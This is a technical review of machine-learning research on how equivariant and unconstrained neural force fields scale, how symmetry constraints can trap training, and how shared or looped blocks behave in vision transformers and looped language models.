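A force field predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each one. Chemists use learned force fields in place of slow quantum-mechanical calculations. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular configurations, showing each configuration once. In all four, atoms repeatedly exchange messages with their neighbours. The networks differ in how they represent directions and in how many atoms determine a message:

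| Network | Treatment of rotations | Atoms per message | Parameter exponent $\alpha$ | Data exponent $\beta$ | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNN | No constraint | 2 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.142 |
| EGNN | Equivariant, with arrows as features | 2 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.173 |
| GemNet-OC | Invariant, using distances and angles | 4 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.255 |
| eSEN | Equivariant, with more complex features | 2 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.403 |

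eSEN's features belong to higher irreducible representations of the rotation group, which describe finer angular detail than an arrow can. With $C$ measured in units of $10^{15}$ operations, the fitted laws for the first and last networks are

$$L_{\text{MPNN}} = 0.928\, C^{-0.142}, \qquad L_{\text{eSEN}} = 0.703\, C^{-0.403},$$

so the ratio of their losses is $1.32\, C^{0.261}$. At $10^{16}$ operations ($C = 10$), the unconstrained network's loss is 2.4 times that of eSEN. At $10^{17}$, it is 4.4 times as high. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the ratio by about 1.8, whereas in the rigid-body experiment the ratio stayed close to 2.

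Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also fitted laws relating loss to training time on identical hardware, which addresses the main weakness of comparing models by operation count. Under these laws, the unconstrained network's loss is 2.1 times that of the equivariant network, eSEN, after one hour on a GPU and 3.6 times after ten hours. eSEN's slower operations therefore do not cancel its advantage here.

They conclude that equivariance matters more at larger scales, and that the exponents rise with the "degree" of equivariance. In the table, however, the compute exponent of the equivariant EGNN is only 0.03 higher than that of the unconstrained MPNN, which also uses two atoms per message. eSEN's exponent is another 0.23 higher, although both it and EGNN respect rotations. Adding finer angular features to eSEN raised its exponent from 0.35 to 0.40 without making it any more symmetric. Most of the improvement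 must therefore come from something other than the symmetry constraint, probably the richer geometric features. Equivariant design makes such features easy to use, but an unconstrained network can also take them as inputs.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh note that the size of the effect is hard to explain. A molecule with $n$ atoms has $3n$ coordinates, and the rotation group has only three dimensions, so removing rotations barely reduces the number of dimensions the network has to learn about. They call for a theory to explain the larger exponents.

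### The disagreement about parameters

In both studies, equivariant models learn faster from additional data, but the results for additional parameters conflict. In Brehmer and colleagues' fit, $\alpha$ is 0.909 for the ordinary transformer and 0.348 for the equivariant one. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found the opposite order, with $\alpha$ at 0.28 for the unconstrained network and 0.82 for eSEN.

This difference explains why one group found a steady lead and the other a growing one. The exponent for compute follows from the other two:

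$$\gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha + \beta}.$$

In the rigid-body task, the ordinary transformer has a larger $\alpha$ and a smaller $\beta$ than the equivariant one, but their $\gamma$ values are nearly the same. For force fields, both exponents are larger in the equivariant networks, so $\gamma$ is larger too. If GATr had the ordinary transformer's $\alpha$ of 0.909 and its own $\beta$ of 0.734, its $\gamma$ would be 0.41, about the same as eSEN's.

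The exponents also imply different ways to divide extra compute between model size and training data. For ten times the compute, Brehmer and colleagues' laws imply that the ordinary transformer should be 2.0 times as large and trained on 5.1 times as many tokens, while the equivariant transformer should be 4.8 times as large and trained on 2.1 times as many. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that model size and training data should grow by roughly the same factor, about 3.2, whatever the architecture.

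Brehmer and colleagues suggest that the physics of their task may explain the unusual pattern. GATr can represent free flight and gravity with very few features, so even small models do well. Reducing the error further requires precise collision detection, which needs many more features and has little to do with GATr's special design. They also mention differences in the two networks' initialization and proportions.

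Ngo and Ravanbakhsh point out that the tasks are not directly comparable. They also used a different kind of unconstrained network, a message-passing network, because ordinary transformers became unstable when they tried to scale them up. This network got worse with depth, while the equivariant networks improved up to about 12 to 16 layers. Testing both groups' architectures on both tasks would help separate the effect of the task from that of the network.

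### What data augmentation can replace

Data augmentation means training on transformed copies of the examples, such as the same scene turned by a random angle. Brehmer and colleagues tested how well it substitutes for built-in symmetry by fixing the training compute at $10^{18}$ operations and varying the number of different tokens in the dataset from 2 million to 200 billion. They trained the networks with one pass over the largest dataset and repeated passes over the smaller ones.

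Without augmentation, the equivariant model's lead widened as the dataset shrank. The researchers then trained the ordinary transformer on scenes that were randomly shifted horizontally and rotated about the vertical axis, differently in each pass. After thousands of passes over a small dataset, the ordinary transformer did as well as the equivariant model. With a single pass over a large dataset, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant model kept its lead.

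Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained on 1% of their data, repeated 100 times. The unconstrained network eventually overfitted unless the data were augmented, in which case its loss followed nearly the same scaling law as on fresh data, with an exponent of about 0.14. eSEN also kept its exponent, so its lead continued to grow. Augmentation made up for the lack of new examples but did not let the unconstrained network use compute as efficiently as eSEN. Brehmer and colleagues' data experiment could not have revealed such a difference, because it used a single compute budget.

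Penalising asymmetry during training did not change the compute exponent either. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh added a loss term computed on five rotated copies of every example, so training took six times as much compute. The network learned slightly more from each example, but not enough to make up for the extra computation. Averaging the predictions over several rotations after training lowered the loss by a constant factor, and the benefit soon levelled off as they added more rotations.

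Some symmetries are much easier to learn from examples than others. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, estimate the number of transformed copies that a force field would need. They assume that the energy changes noticeably when an atom moves by 0.1 Å (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre) and that the most distant important neighbour is 4 Å away. Covering the sphere on which that neighbour can lie takes about

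$$\frac{4\pi\,(4\ \text{Å})^2}{(0.1\ \text{Å})^2} \approx 20{,}000$$

orientations. This is feasible, especially since a large dataset already contains similar groups of atoms in different orientations. Inversion, which turns every position into its opposite, needs only two copies. But 30 neighbouring atoms have $30! \approx 2.7 \times 10^{32}$ orderings, which no dataset could cover. Modern force fields therefore almost always build in permutation symmetry, and the "unconstrained" ones usually drop only the rotations and reflections.

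### Molecular models without built-in rotation

The best-known system to drop built-in equivariance is AlphaFold 3 (Abramson et al., 2024), which predicts the structures of proteins and of the molecules that bind to them. Its predecessor was strictly equivariant. According to Brehmer and colleagues, the AlphaFold 3 team and a team predicting the shapes of small molecules found no benefit from equivariant architectures and used data augmentation instead. This is weaker evidence than a controlled scaling experiment, because AlphaFold 3 also differed from its predecessor in other ways. Still, AlphaFold 3 made the unconstrained approach respectable for problems with exact geometric symmetry.

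Researchers have since tried the same approach with force fields. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) adds a training objective that encourages a general-purpose transformer's hidden features to become equivariant. Bigi and colleagues enlarged the Point-Edge Transformer (PET), which applies ordinary attention to the links between neighbouring atoms, and relied on random rotations of the training data.

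PET's results are hard to reconcile with the claim that unconstrained models fall ever further behind. On Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for finding stable crystals, a 730-million-parameter version scored 0.924 on the main classification measure, compared with 0.925 for eSEN. On SPICE, a collection of small and biologically relevant molecules, a smaller PET had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven test sets and lower force errors on five. Its energy error on molecules from the PubChem database was 0.09 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom, compared with 0.15 for eSEN.

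eSEN is the same architecture that did best in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's experiments. Its growing lead there was over a simple message-passing network, so some of that lead probably reflects a weak unconstrained competitor. On the other hand, Bigi and colleagues trained PET on SPICE for three times as many passes as eSEN's developers reported. They estimate that the total compute was similar, because each pass costs less, but eSEN's training time was not available to check this. They also averaged PET's predictions over a grid of rotations in the crystal benchmark, although this mattered for only one of the measures. PET's success shows that an unconstrained force field can be among the best available, but not how its error would scale at matched budgets.

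Learned symmetry remains approximate. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) scored many force fields on how well they preserve rotational symmetry. Those with built-in symmetry scored above 0.98, and mostly 1.000, while PET and two other unconstrained families scored close to zero. A score near zero overstates the problem. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (Domina, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) compared PET's errors from imperfect symmetry with its total prediction errors. The median ratio was 10% for energies and 31% for directly predicted forces. The certification paper recommends adding rotated copies to the training data, but PET's developers already do this.

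Small asymmetries can still change a simulation's result. Titanium atoms can form a cubic arrangement that is unstable at low temperature. By Curie's principle, an equivariant model must predict zero force on every atom in this arrangement, so a simulation that starts from it never leaves it. In Bigi and colleagues' simulation, PET's slight asymmetry set the atoms moving, and the crystal settled into a more stable arrangement.

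This can be an advantage, since real atoms wouldn't stay in the unstable arrangement either, but it can also cause errors in software that classifies crystals by symmetry. Bigi and colleagues let about 257,000 crystals settle using forces that PET predicted directly. The software recognised the original symmetry in only 16% of them with a strict tolerance of 0.01 Å, compared with 81% at 0.1 Å. Computing the forces from the predicted energy raised these figures to 70% and 88%.

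### How a symmetric network can get stuck

The scaling laws describe the errors that training reached, which may be higher than the lowest errors the architectures can achieve. *A Tale of Two Symmetries* (Xie and Smidt, 2025) shows that a symmetry constraint can trap training in a poor solution even when the constrained network can represent a perfect one. The cause is a parameter symmetry of the unconstrained network.

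Their construction uses the permutation-equivariant 3×3 layer from the start of this account. Write $\theta_1$ for its diagonal weight and $\theta_2$ for its off-diagonal weight, and add up the three hidden neurons:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \sigma\Big(\theta_1 x_i + \theta_2 \sum_{j \ne i} x_j\Big).$$

The parameter symmetry is the swap of two hidden neurons, which exchanges two rows of the weight matrix:

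$$\begin{pmatrix} \theta_1 & \theta_2 & \theta_2 \\ \theta_2 & \theta_1 & \theta_2 \\ \theta_2 & \theta_2 & \theta_1 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} \theta_2 & \theta_1 & \theta_2 \\ \theta_1 & \theta_2 & \theta_2 \\ \theta_2 & \theta_2 & \theta_1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The new matrix computes the same function but no longer has the form the constraint requires, unless $\theta_1 = \theta_2$. Xie and Smidt call this a hidden symmetry because an analyst looking only at the constrained weights would miss it.

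The symmetry constraint still affects training. When $\theta_1 = \theta_2$, the three neurons are identical, so they receive identical updates and stay identical. The line $\theta_1 = \theta_2$ divides the plane of possible weights into two halves, and gradient descent in small steps can't cross from one to the other. An unconstrained network has similar barriers, but they do no harm because reordering the neurons turns one side into the other, so both sides contain the same functions. In the symmetric network, the two halves can contain different functions. Xie and Smidt prove that a minimum in one half implies another minimum elsewhere, as long as the loss rises far from the origin and no critical point is degenerate (flat in some direction).

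A small example, not taken from their paper, shows how poor the second minimum can be. Let the target be $\sigma(x_1) + \sigma(x_2) + \sigma(x_3)$, where $\sigma$ is ReLU and the inputs are independent standard normals. The weights $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0$ reproduce the target exactly. The mean squared error, which can be calculated exactly for ReLU neurons, has a second minimum of 0.048 near $\theta_1 = -0.32$ and $\theta_2 = 0.66$. On the line between the halves, the error is never below 0.48. Training that starts with $\theta_1$ well below $\theta_2$ will end at the second minimum, where each neuron responds mainly to the two inputs it should ignore.

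Xie and Smidt tested this with a slightly larger network, which had two extra inputs and three extra hidden neurons that permutations leave unchanged. They generated the target outputs with a randomly chosen network of the same design, so zero error was possible. They trained $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ from many starting points, with all other weights already correct. One region of starting points led to the perfect solution and the other to the poor one.

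The boundary between the regions was curved at first because $\theta_2$ appears in six entries of the matrix and $\theta_1$ in only three. Equal updates to the entries therefore do not give equal updates to $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. Rescaling the diagonal weight by $\sqrt2$ corrected this, and the boundary became straight, as the theory predicts.

### Relaxing the constraint and restoring it

Next, Xie and Smidt trained the symmetric network until it reached the poor minimum, then removed the constraint and continued training. The poor minimum was a saddle point of the unconstrained network, so the loss could still decrease in some direction outside the constrained plane. As training followed that direction, the network became less equivariant for a while, then exactly equivariant again, with zero loss.

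The final weights were those of the target network with the hidden neurons in a different order. In the three-neuron example, the neurons might compute $\sigma(x_2)$, $\sigma(x_3)$ and $\sigma(x_1)$. Swapping the first two inputs would then exchange the first and third neurons, whereas the original constraint required it to exchange the first and second. The network is layerwise equivariant again, but with a different group action on its hidden layer, and training had to break the symmetry to get from one action to the other.

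Other researchers had already used temporary relaxation without this explanation. Xie and Smidt describe a method that Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues published in 2024. It adds an unconstrained matrix $V$ to each equivariant layer $W$, so that the layer computes

$$Wx + \lambda Vx,$$

and it penalises departures from equivariance during training. At the end it removes $V$, which makes the model exactly equivariant again. This improved a variety of equivariant models, though Xie and Smidt note that the gains were often small.

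Later methods differ mainly in how they control the relaxation. *Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization* (2025) starts with an easier, non-equivariant problem and automatically adjusts the constraint until it is strict. *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation* (2026) learns how much freedom each layer needs, because the best choice varies between models and tasks. To avoid the overhead of an extra matrix in every layer, Michaeli and colleagues add a position-dependent input and gradually reduce it to zero. Their relaxed models matched or outperformed the strictly trained ones and were exactly equivariant afterwards.

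The experiment by Xie and Smidt suggests why such gains might be limited. These methods return to the group action that the designer originally chose, but the better solution may use another. Suppose training has found the zero-error reordered solution in the three-neuron example. Projecting its matrix onto the original constraint by group averaging gives $\theta_1 = 0$ and $\theta_2 = \tfrac12$, with an error of 0.24, five times that of the poor minimum from which the network escaped. Relabelling the neurons before restoring the constraint would avoid this error. Methods that tighten the constraint gradually give the weights a chance to adapt, but the weights may still end up in the wrong half.

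It is unclear how often large models have this problem. The theorem guarantees a second minimum only if the weights that make the neurons identical form a set with exactly one dimension fewer than the whole space. In the example, one equation, $\theta_1 = \theta_2$, describes that set. If every element of the input has two features, the neurons coincide only when two such equations hold. The set then no longer divides the space, so training can go around it. Layers with many features per element should therefore be less prone to this problem. Xie and Smidt do not know how to extend the analysis to networks that multiply geometric features together, as many equivariant force fields do, and they can't yet say when relaxation will work.

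### Looking inside an unconstrained force field

Brehmer and colleagues, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, and Bigi and colleagues compared models by prediction error, by training compute or speed and, for PET, by how useful the results were in simulations. None of them asked whether the equivariant model was easier to interpret or compared the models' outputs input by input. Xie and Smidt could read the weights of their network, but they chose it for its simplicity and were studying how it trains.

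Domina and colleagues, who studied an unconstrained model called PET, came closest to the question of interpretability. They measured how much of each hidden layer belongs to each irreducible representation of the group of rotations and reflections. With mirroring alone, suppose a hidden neuron has the value 3 for an input and 1 for its mirror image. Its invariant part is the average, 2, and its sign-changing part is the deviation from that average, 1. Their squares, 4 and 1, add to 5, which is also the average of $3^2$ and $1^2$, so the neuron is 80% invariant and 20% sign-changing. For the full group, they rotated and reflected the input many times and split the hidden values into more types in the same way.

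For about the first 20 passes through the data, all of PET's outputs were almost entirely invariant. The directly predicted forces then quite suddenly began to rotate like vectors, as forces should. Simple feature types dominated most layers, although the features for links between atoms also contained finer angular detail. The final linear layer removed most of the feature types that did not belong in the prediction.

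This analysis can explain why training stalls. Domina and colleagues trained PET to predict a number that changes sign when a molecule is replaced by its mirror image. Constructing such a number requires combining at least three arrows, but PET's inputs provide only distances and individual arrows. For about 120 passes, the error barely moved and the hidden layers contained almost no features of the required type. When these features appeared, the error began to fall steeply.

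In a harder test, the target was a component of a molecule's electron density with very fine angular detail. PET failed to learn it in 2,000 passes and predicted values close to zero. The researchers then replaced its geometric inputs with functions that contain more angular detail, leaving the rest of the network unconstrained. A small increase in detail did not help, but a larger one allowed PET to learn the target. Knowing the types of feature was enough to diagnose and repair the failure without imposing equivariance. An equivariant force field would have made the diagnosis easier, because its designer assigns a type to every feature in advance. But the type specifies only how a feature changes under rotation, so an analyst would still have to find out what the feature represents and how the network uses it.

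## One block repeated in place of many layers

The constraints so far tie weights within a layer. A network can also share weights across depth by applying one block repeatedly instead of a stack of different blocks. This makes its layers interchangeable, as convolution does for positions in an image, although it need not correspond to any symmetry of the task. The in-context classifier has a weaker regularity, because its layers share a form but not their coefficients. Researchers have trained vision and language models with shared blocks from scratch. They have also fitted shared blocks to the activations of an existing vision transformer, which tests more directly whether the constraint preserves what a particular model computes.

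### Depth as an iterated map

In an ordinary network, each layer applies its own function to the state it receives. With a shared block $F$, the computation becomes

$$x_{t+1} = F(x_t),$$

which is an iterated map, with depth in the role of time. An analyst can then ask whether the map has a fixed point (a state that $F$ leaves unchanged), whether the states converge to it, and whether small disturbances grow or die out along the way.

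Take $F(x) = 0.5x + e$, where $e$ is the network's input. Starting from 0 with $e = 1$, the state goes to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards the fixed point, $2e = 2$. Any error in the state halves at each step, so after ten steps less than a thousandth of it remains. With a slope of 1.5 instead of 0.5, the error would grow by half at each step.

Suppose instead that the network starts at $x_0 = e$ and then repeats $F(x) = 0.5x$. The state converges to 0 for every input, so information about the input is lost. Many designs therefore feed the input into every repetition. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) notes that this makes the fixed point depend on the input.

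These tools don't guarantee a simple explanation. The rule $x \to rx(1-x)$, whose long-run behaviour can be practically unpredictable, is also an iterated map.

### What a repeated layer cannot do at the same width

Let a network have two linear layers acting on pairs of numbers. The first leaves $(x_1, x_2)$ unchanged and the second changes the sign of $x_2$. Their product is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

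with determinant $-1$. If one real matrix $M$ replaced both layers, the product would be $M^2$, whose determinant is $(\det M)^2$ and can't be negative. No repeated real 2×2 layer computes this function.

One extra dimension removes the obstacle. Append a zero to the input and repeat the layer

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & -2 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (x_1, x_2, 0) \to (x_1, x_2, x_2) \to (x_1, -x_2, x_2).$$

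The first two coordinates match the original network's after both passes. The third is zero on the first pass and a copy of $x_2$ on the second, so the same weights can act differently each time.

Any two $n \times n$ layers $A$ and $B$ fit into one repeated layer of twice the width:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & B \\ A & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ Ax \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & B \\ A & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ Ax \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} BAx \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

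This also works with a ReLU after each layer, provided there are no biases. Sharing weights across depth therefore restricts a network of fixed width, but the restriction disappears if the network can be made wide enough. The wide layer is no easier to read, because it stores $A$ and $B$ side by side and the network can still carry out a different computation at every step while repeating a single block.

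### Finding phases in a trained vision transformer

*Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* (Jacobs, Fel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that trained vision transformers already reuse a few computations. Its block-recurrent hypothesis is that a few distinct blocks, each repeated several times, can reproduce the activations of all the original layers with the same amount of computation. The hypothesis allows an error $\varepsilon$ but doesn't fix its size, so whether it holds is a matter of degree.

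The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the same token's activations at each pair of layers. In many models, the resulting table showed square patches along its diagonal, meaning that neighbouring layers formed groups with similar activations. An algorithm then divided the layers into $k$ consecutive groups, or phases, choosing the boundaries to maximise the sum of the groups' average internal similarities.

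The main experiment used the 12-layer DINOv2 vision transformer. With two phases, the algorithm grouped layers 1–7 and 8–12. With three, it split the second group into 8–10 and 11–12, and with four it also split the first into 1–4 and 5–7.

Two neighbouring layers of a transformer can have nearly the same activations even if they compute quite different things, because each layer adds its output to its input. To find out whether the layers in a phase were interchangeable, Jacobs and colleagues replaced one, two or three layers of DINOv2 with copies of others. Accuracy was preserved when the copies came from the same phase and collapsed when they came from a different one. This is good evidence of reuse because the swaps involved no new training. But layers in the same phase are also closer together on average, so a stricter test would compare swaps over equal distances within a phase and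 across a phase boundary.

### Fitting a surrogate to the activations

Jacobs and colleagues then built a surrogate called Raptor, with one trainable block per phase. A three-block Raptor applies its first block seven times, its second three times and its third twice. It keeps DINOv2's frozen first step, which turns image patches into tokens. Unlike the symmetric classifier of Lutz and colleagues, which learned the task separately, Raptor is trained to reproduce the activations of all 12 DINOv2 layers.

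Each block first learns its own phase separately. Part of its training error measures how well it predicts each layer's activations from DINOv2's true activations at the layer before. The rest measures how well it predicts them from its own earlier predictions, as it must in use. The weight on the first part gradually falls to zero, and in a second stage the blocks train together as one network. A three-block model trained only on true activations reached just 3.9% accuracy, because its blocks never learned to handle their own accumulated errors.

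To compare the models, the researchers froze them and fitted simple output layers for three tasks: classifying ImageNet photographs, labelling every part of a scene and estimating depth. ViT-B is the model that Raptor imitates, and ViT-S is a smaller member of the DINOv2 family:

| Model | Distinct blocks | ImageNet accuracy | Scene labelling (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
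| Raptor | 2 | 81.2% | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Raptor | 3 | 83.0% | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Raptor | 4 | 83.2% | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 12 | 84.5% | 47.5 | 0.578 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S | 12 | 80.9% | 44.6 | 0.600 |

Two blocks keep 96% of the original's classification accuracy and three keep 98%. Performance drops more on the other two tasks, which depend on detail in individual patches. Three blocks keep about 91% of the scene-labelling score, and even the four-block version does worse than ViT-S on both tasks. A three-block Raptor has about as many parameters as ViT-S but needs as much computation as ViT-B, so it would be a poor way to compress the model, though compression was not the researchers' aim.

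The three-block surrogate reached 82.4% accuracy with DINOv2's own classifier, which was not trained on Raptor's activations. This result is less prominent but is stronger evidence that the surrogate preserves behaviour, because the surrogate's final activations must carry most of the class information in the same coordinates as the original's.

The match is still far from exact. The cosine similarity between Raptor's activations and DINOv2's is mostly above 0.7 across the layers. At 0.7, about half of a vector's squared length is orthogonal to the target. Jacobs and colleagues compared the two models' accuracies and activations, but not their predictions on individual images or their sensitivity to changes in the input.

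### How much the surrogate says about the original

Raptor's blocks differ slightly between repetitions because a small network computes scaling factors from the layer's index for the attention output, the MLP output and the final state. In the reflection example, a factor of 1 on the first pass and $-1$ on the second would solve the problem without an extra dimension. The scaling probably matters less in practice than this example suggests. The scaling network has only about 40,000 weights, compared with about 7 million in a block, and adding it raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.2% at an early stage of the three-block experiment.

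Even without the scaling, a good fit would not show that the original layers do the same thing. A block with 7 million weights may use the activations to track how far the computation has got, as the repeated 3×3 matrix uses the third coordinate, and approximate a different layer at each repeat. The swap test is an important complement to the surrogate because it uses the original layers.

Raptor also reproduced untrained transformers better than trained ones, so some of the compressibility must come from the architecture, whether or not training has led the network to reuse a computation. The choice of phases mattered too, though perhaps only moderately. In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-100 images, the algorithm's boundaries often gave accuracies more than one standard deviation above those of random divisions.

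Training affects how easily the model compresses. When Jacobs and colleagues randomly skipped layers while training the original model, a technique called stochastic depth, its layers became more alike and the surrogate fitted better. This makes sense because a layer can't depend on its neighbour's exact output if that neighbour is sometimes skipped. The fit got worse once the original model began to overfit.

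### What the dynamical analysis found

Jacobs and colleagues then treated depth as time and studied how activations move through the original DINOv2-Giant rather than a surrogate. This model is larger than the one they had imitated. It has three kinds of token: one for each image patch, a class token that gathers information about the whole image, and four registers, which are extra tokens not tied to any patch. Activations grow from layer to layer, so they don't settle at a fixed point in the ordinary sense. The researchers instead rescaled each one to length 1 and followed its direction.

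The directions moved smoothly towards their final values, and images of the same class ended in the same region. Jacobs and colleagues interpret these regions as attractors. Part of the evidence is weaker than it looks, because they measured each layer's similarity to the last layer, which has to reach 1 at the last layer. A flat curve before the end suggests convergence, but repeating a surrogate's final block beyond the usual depth would better test whether the directions stay fixed.

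They also disturbed the activations slightly at different depths. On average, the disturbed path bent back towards the original one, as expected near an attractor. The details for patch tokens are unclear. According to the main text, the effect on the output shrinks when the disturbance comes later, but according to a figure caption, it shrinks when more layers remain. Only the caption's version would mean that the layers dampen errors. The main text's version could simply reflect the growth of the activations, since a disturbance of fixed size turns a longer vector through a smaller angle.

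Register tokens turned slowly, patch tokens somewhat faster, and the class token made sharp turns near the end. Speeds changed abruptly at the phase boundaries, but this adds little independent support for the division into phases, because the researchers calculated speeds from the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers, which the boundary algorithm also uses. In the final phase, token updates lay mostly in about six dimensions, and the patch tokens increasingly moved together.

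The researchers fitted a single linear map to the step from each layer to the next. Its eigenvalues lay just inside the unit circle, mostly near 1. A component with an eigenvalue of 0.95, for example, keeps 95% of its size at each step, so it fades slowly. The class token's eigenvalues were closest to 1. But the researchers had rescaled every state to the same length, which already made eigenvalues far from the unit circle unlikely.

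These findings describe how the activations move but not the rule that produces the movement. They also didn't require shared weights, so the surrogate served to justify viewing depth as repetition. Nobody has yet used Raptor's few blocks to work out what DINOv2 computes, and each block is as large and as hard to interpret as an ordinary layer.

### One block trained from scratch

Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, went further and replaced the whole stack with a single block. They trained it on ImageNet from random weights, so their experiment tests whether such a network can match the accuracy of an ordinary one, not whether it reproduces a given model. Each pair below used the same training recipe and the same amount of computation:

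| Width | Block applications | Parameters, ordinary (millions) | Parameters, single block (millions) | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, single block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 12 | 22.0 | 2.5 | 78.2% | 68.1% |
| 768 | 12 | 86.6 | 8.6 | 78.9% | 77.9% |
| 1,024 | 24 | 304.3 | 14.6 | 80.8% | 80.5% |

The performance gap between one repeated block and separate layers shrinks from 10 points to 0.3 as the network gets wider. At the smallest width, adding repetitions or attention heads did not close the gap. The toy calculation suggests that width helps because extra dimensions give one block room to do several jobs.

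A single block also makes some analyses easier. In an ordinary transformer, neuron 17 of layer 3 has no particular relation to neuron 17 of layer 9, but here they are the same neuron with the same weights, so Byra and colleagues could follow one component through all 12 steps. The attention head that best located the main object was most accurate around the middle of the computation, then got worse while classification kept improving. Images made to excite a given neuron changed from simple textures at early steps to more structured patterns at later ones.

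The researchers also used singular value decomposition to split each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts, or directions, and measured how much the classification error depended on each one at each step. The important directions stayed fairly constant for patch tokens but changed considerably for the class token, with a marked reorganisation around steps 8 and 9 in the first layer of the MLP.

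The same weights do different things at different steps. An analyst has one twelfth as many neurons to examine but may need several explanations for each.

### Looped language models at equal size and equal compute

Language models with shared blocks are called looped models. Huginn and Ouro, both from 2025, scaled the design to billions of parameters. Huginn repeats only its middle layers, with separate layers at the beginning and end, while Ouro repeats its whole stack.

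Looping improves performance at equal parameter counts. *LoopFormer* (2026) compares an ordinary three-layer transformer with one that loops a shared stack of three layers. The two perform about equally when the looped model runs few loops, but it does substantially better with more. According to *Looped World Models* (2026), Ouro needs only a half to a third of the parameters of a comparable ordinary model. But running three layers eight times takes about as much compute as running 24 different layers once, so comparing models by parameter count favours the looped one.

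Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, held the computation per token almost constant instead. Their models all executed 20 layers, of which the middle 16 were either all different or a smaller block repeated $r = 2$, 4 or 8 times. They fitted the losses of 116 training runs with

$$L = E + \frac{A}{(N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

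where $N_{\text{once}}$ counts the parameters used once, $N_{\text{rec}}$ those in the repeated block and $D$ the training tokens. If $\varphi$ were 1, a repeated block would be as good as $r$ different ones. If it were 0, repetition would add nothing.

The fitted exponent was 0.46, so running one block four times is about as good as using $4^{0.46} \approx 1.9$ different blocks. A looped model with 410 million parameters and four repetitions ($r = 4$) performed like an ordinary model with 580 million parameters but took as much compute to train as one with a billion. At equal compute, the looped models' loss was 0.03 to 0.06 higher with two repetitions and 0.09 to 0.12 higher with eight repetitions, where perplexity was about 9% to 13% higher.

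The exponent depends on the design. A method that mixes two parallel streams of activations between loops raised it to 0.65. A common shortcut, which skips the early loops when computing gradients, improved the loss by leaving compute for more training data but lowered the exponent to 0.38. Schwethelm and colleagues point out that this difference could not have been seen from the loss alone.

Later experiments have narrowed the gap. In *Truncate or Not?* (2026), models with two loops came within 0.008 of the ordinary models' loss at equal training compute, while using 27% to 32% fewer parameters. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) reports losses 0.005 to 0.039 lower than those of ordinary transformers of the same depth, using 40% to 56% as many transformer parameters.

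Two groups found an advantage for looping in mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many MLPs, called experts, and send each token to only a few. Adding experts to these models adds parameters without adding much computation. *SMELT* (2026) uses this property to match looped and unlooped models on computation per token, total parameters and the memory needed for earlier tokens. In one configuration, looping the middle half of the layers twice meant reducing the width from 1,280 to 1,056 and raising the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288. Across models with up to 54 billion parameters, the looped versions reached the same loss with 6.8% to 18.0% less training compute.

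Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, instead compared models given the same training time. Their looped model with 20 billion parameters overtook an ordinary one with 30 billion after about 600 billion training tokens. The looped model performed roughly 1.42 times as many operations in its main layers but used the hardware more efficiently, so the result is stronger evidence that looping is a good engineering choice than that it makes better use of each operation. Both groups found that two loops worked better than three or more.

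Results on reasoning are less consistent. According to Schwethelm and colleagues, an earlier comparison at equal compute found that looped models had higher loss and stored fewer facts than ordinary models, but matched or beat them on reasoning tests. Among their own models, neither type was consistently better on mathematical word problems.

### Looking inside the loops

The most detailed interpretability study is *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026). It covers Ouro, Huginn, a model called Parcae and a version of Llama that other researchers had converted to a looped design. The repeated part of each model contains several layers, which run in a cycle. If the cycle as a whole leaves a state $x$ unchanged, each layer also has its own fixed point. For a cycle of two layers with $B_2(B_1(x)) = x$, applying $B_1$ to both sides gives

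$$B_1\big(B_2(B_1(x))\big) = B_1(x),$$

so $B_1(x)$ is a fixed point of the cycle that starts with the second layer. The model can therefore keep moving from layer to layer while tracing the same closed path in every loop.

To test for this, the researchers ran the models for 128 loops and measured how far each layer's state was from its final value. Huginn, Parcae and the converted Llama settled quickly, but Ouro kept drifting. Unlike the others, Ouro doesn't feed the input into every loop. In randomly initialised models, no design was stable unless it fed the input into every loop, and designs that normalised activations as Ouro does were unstable even then.

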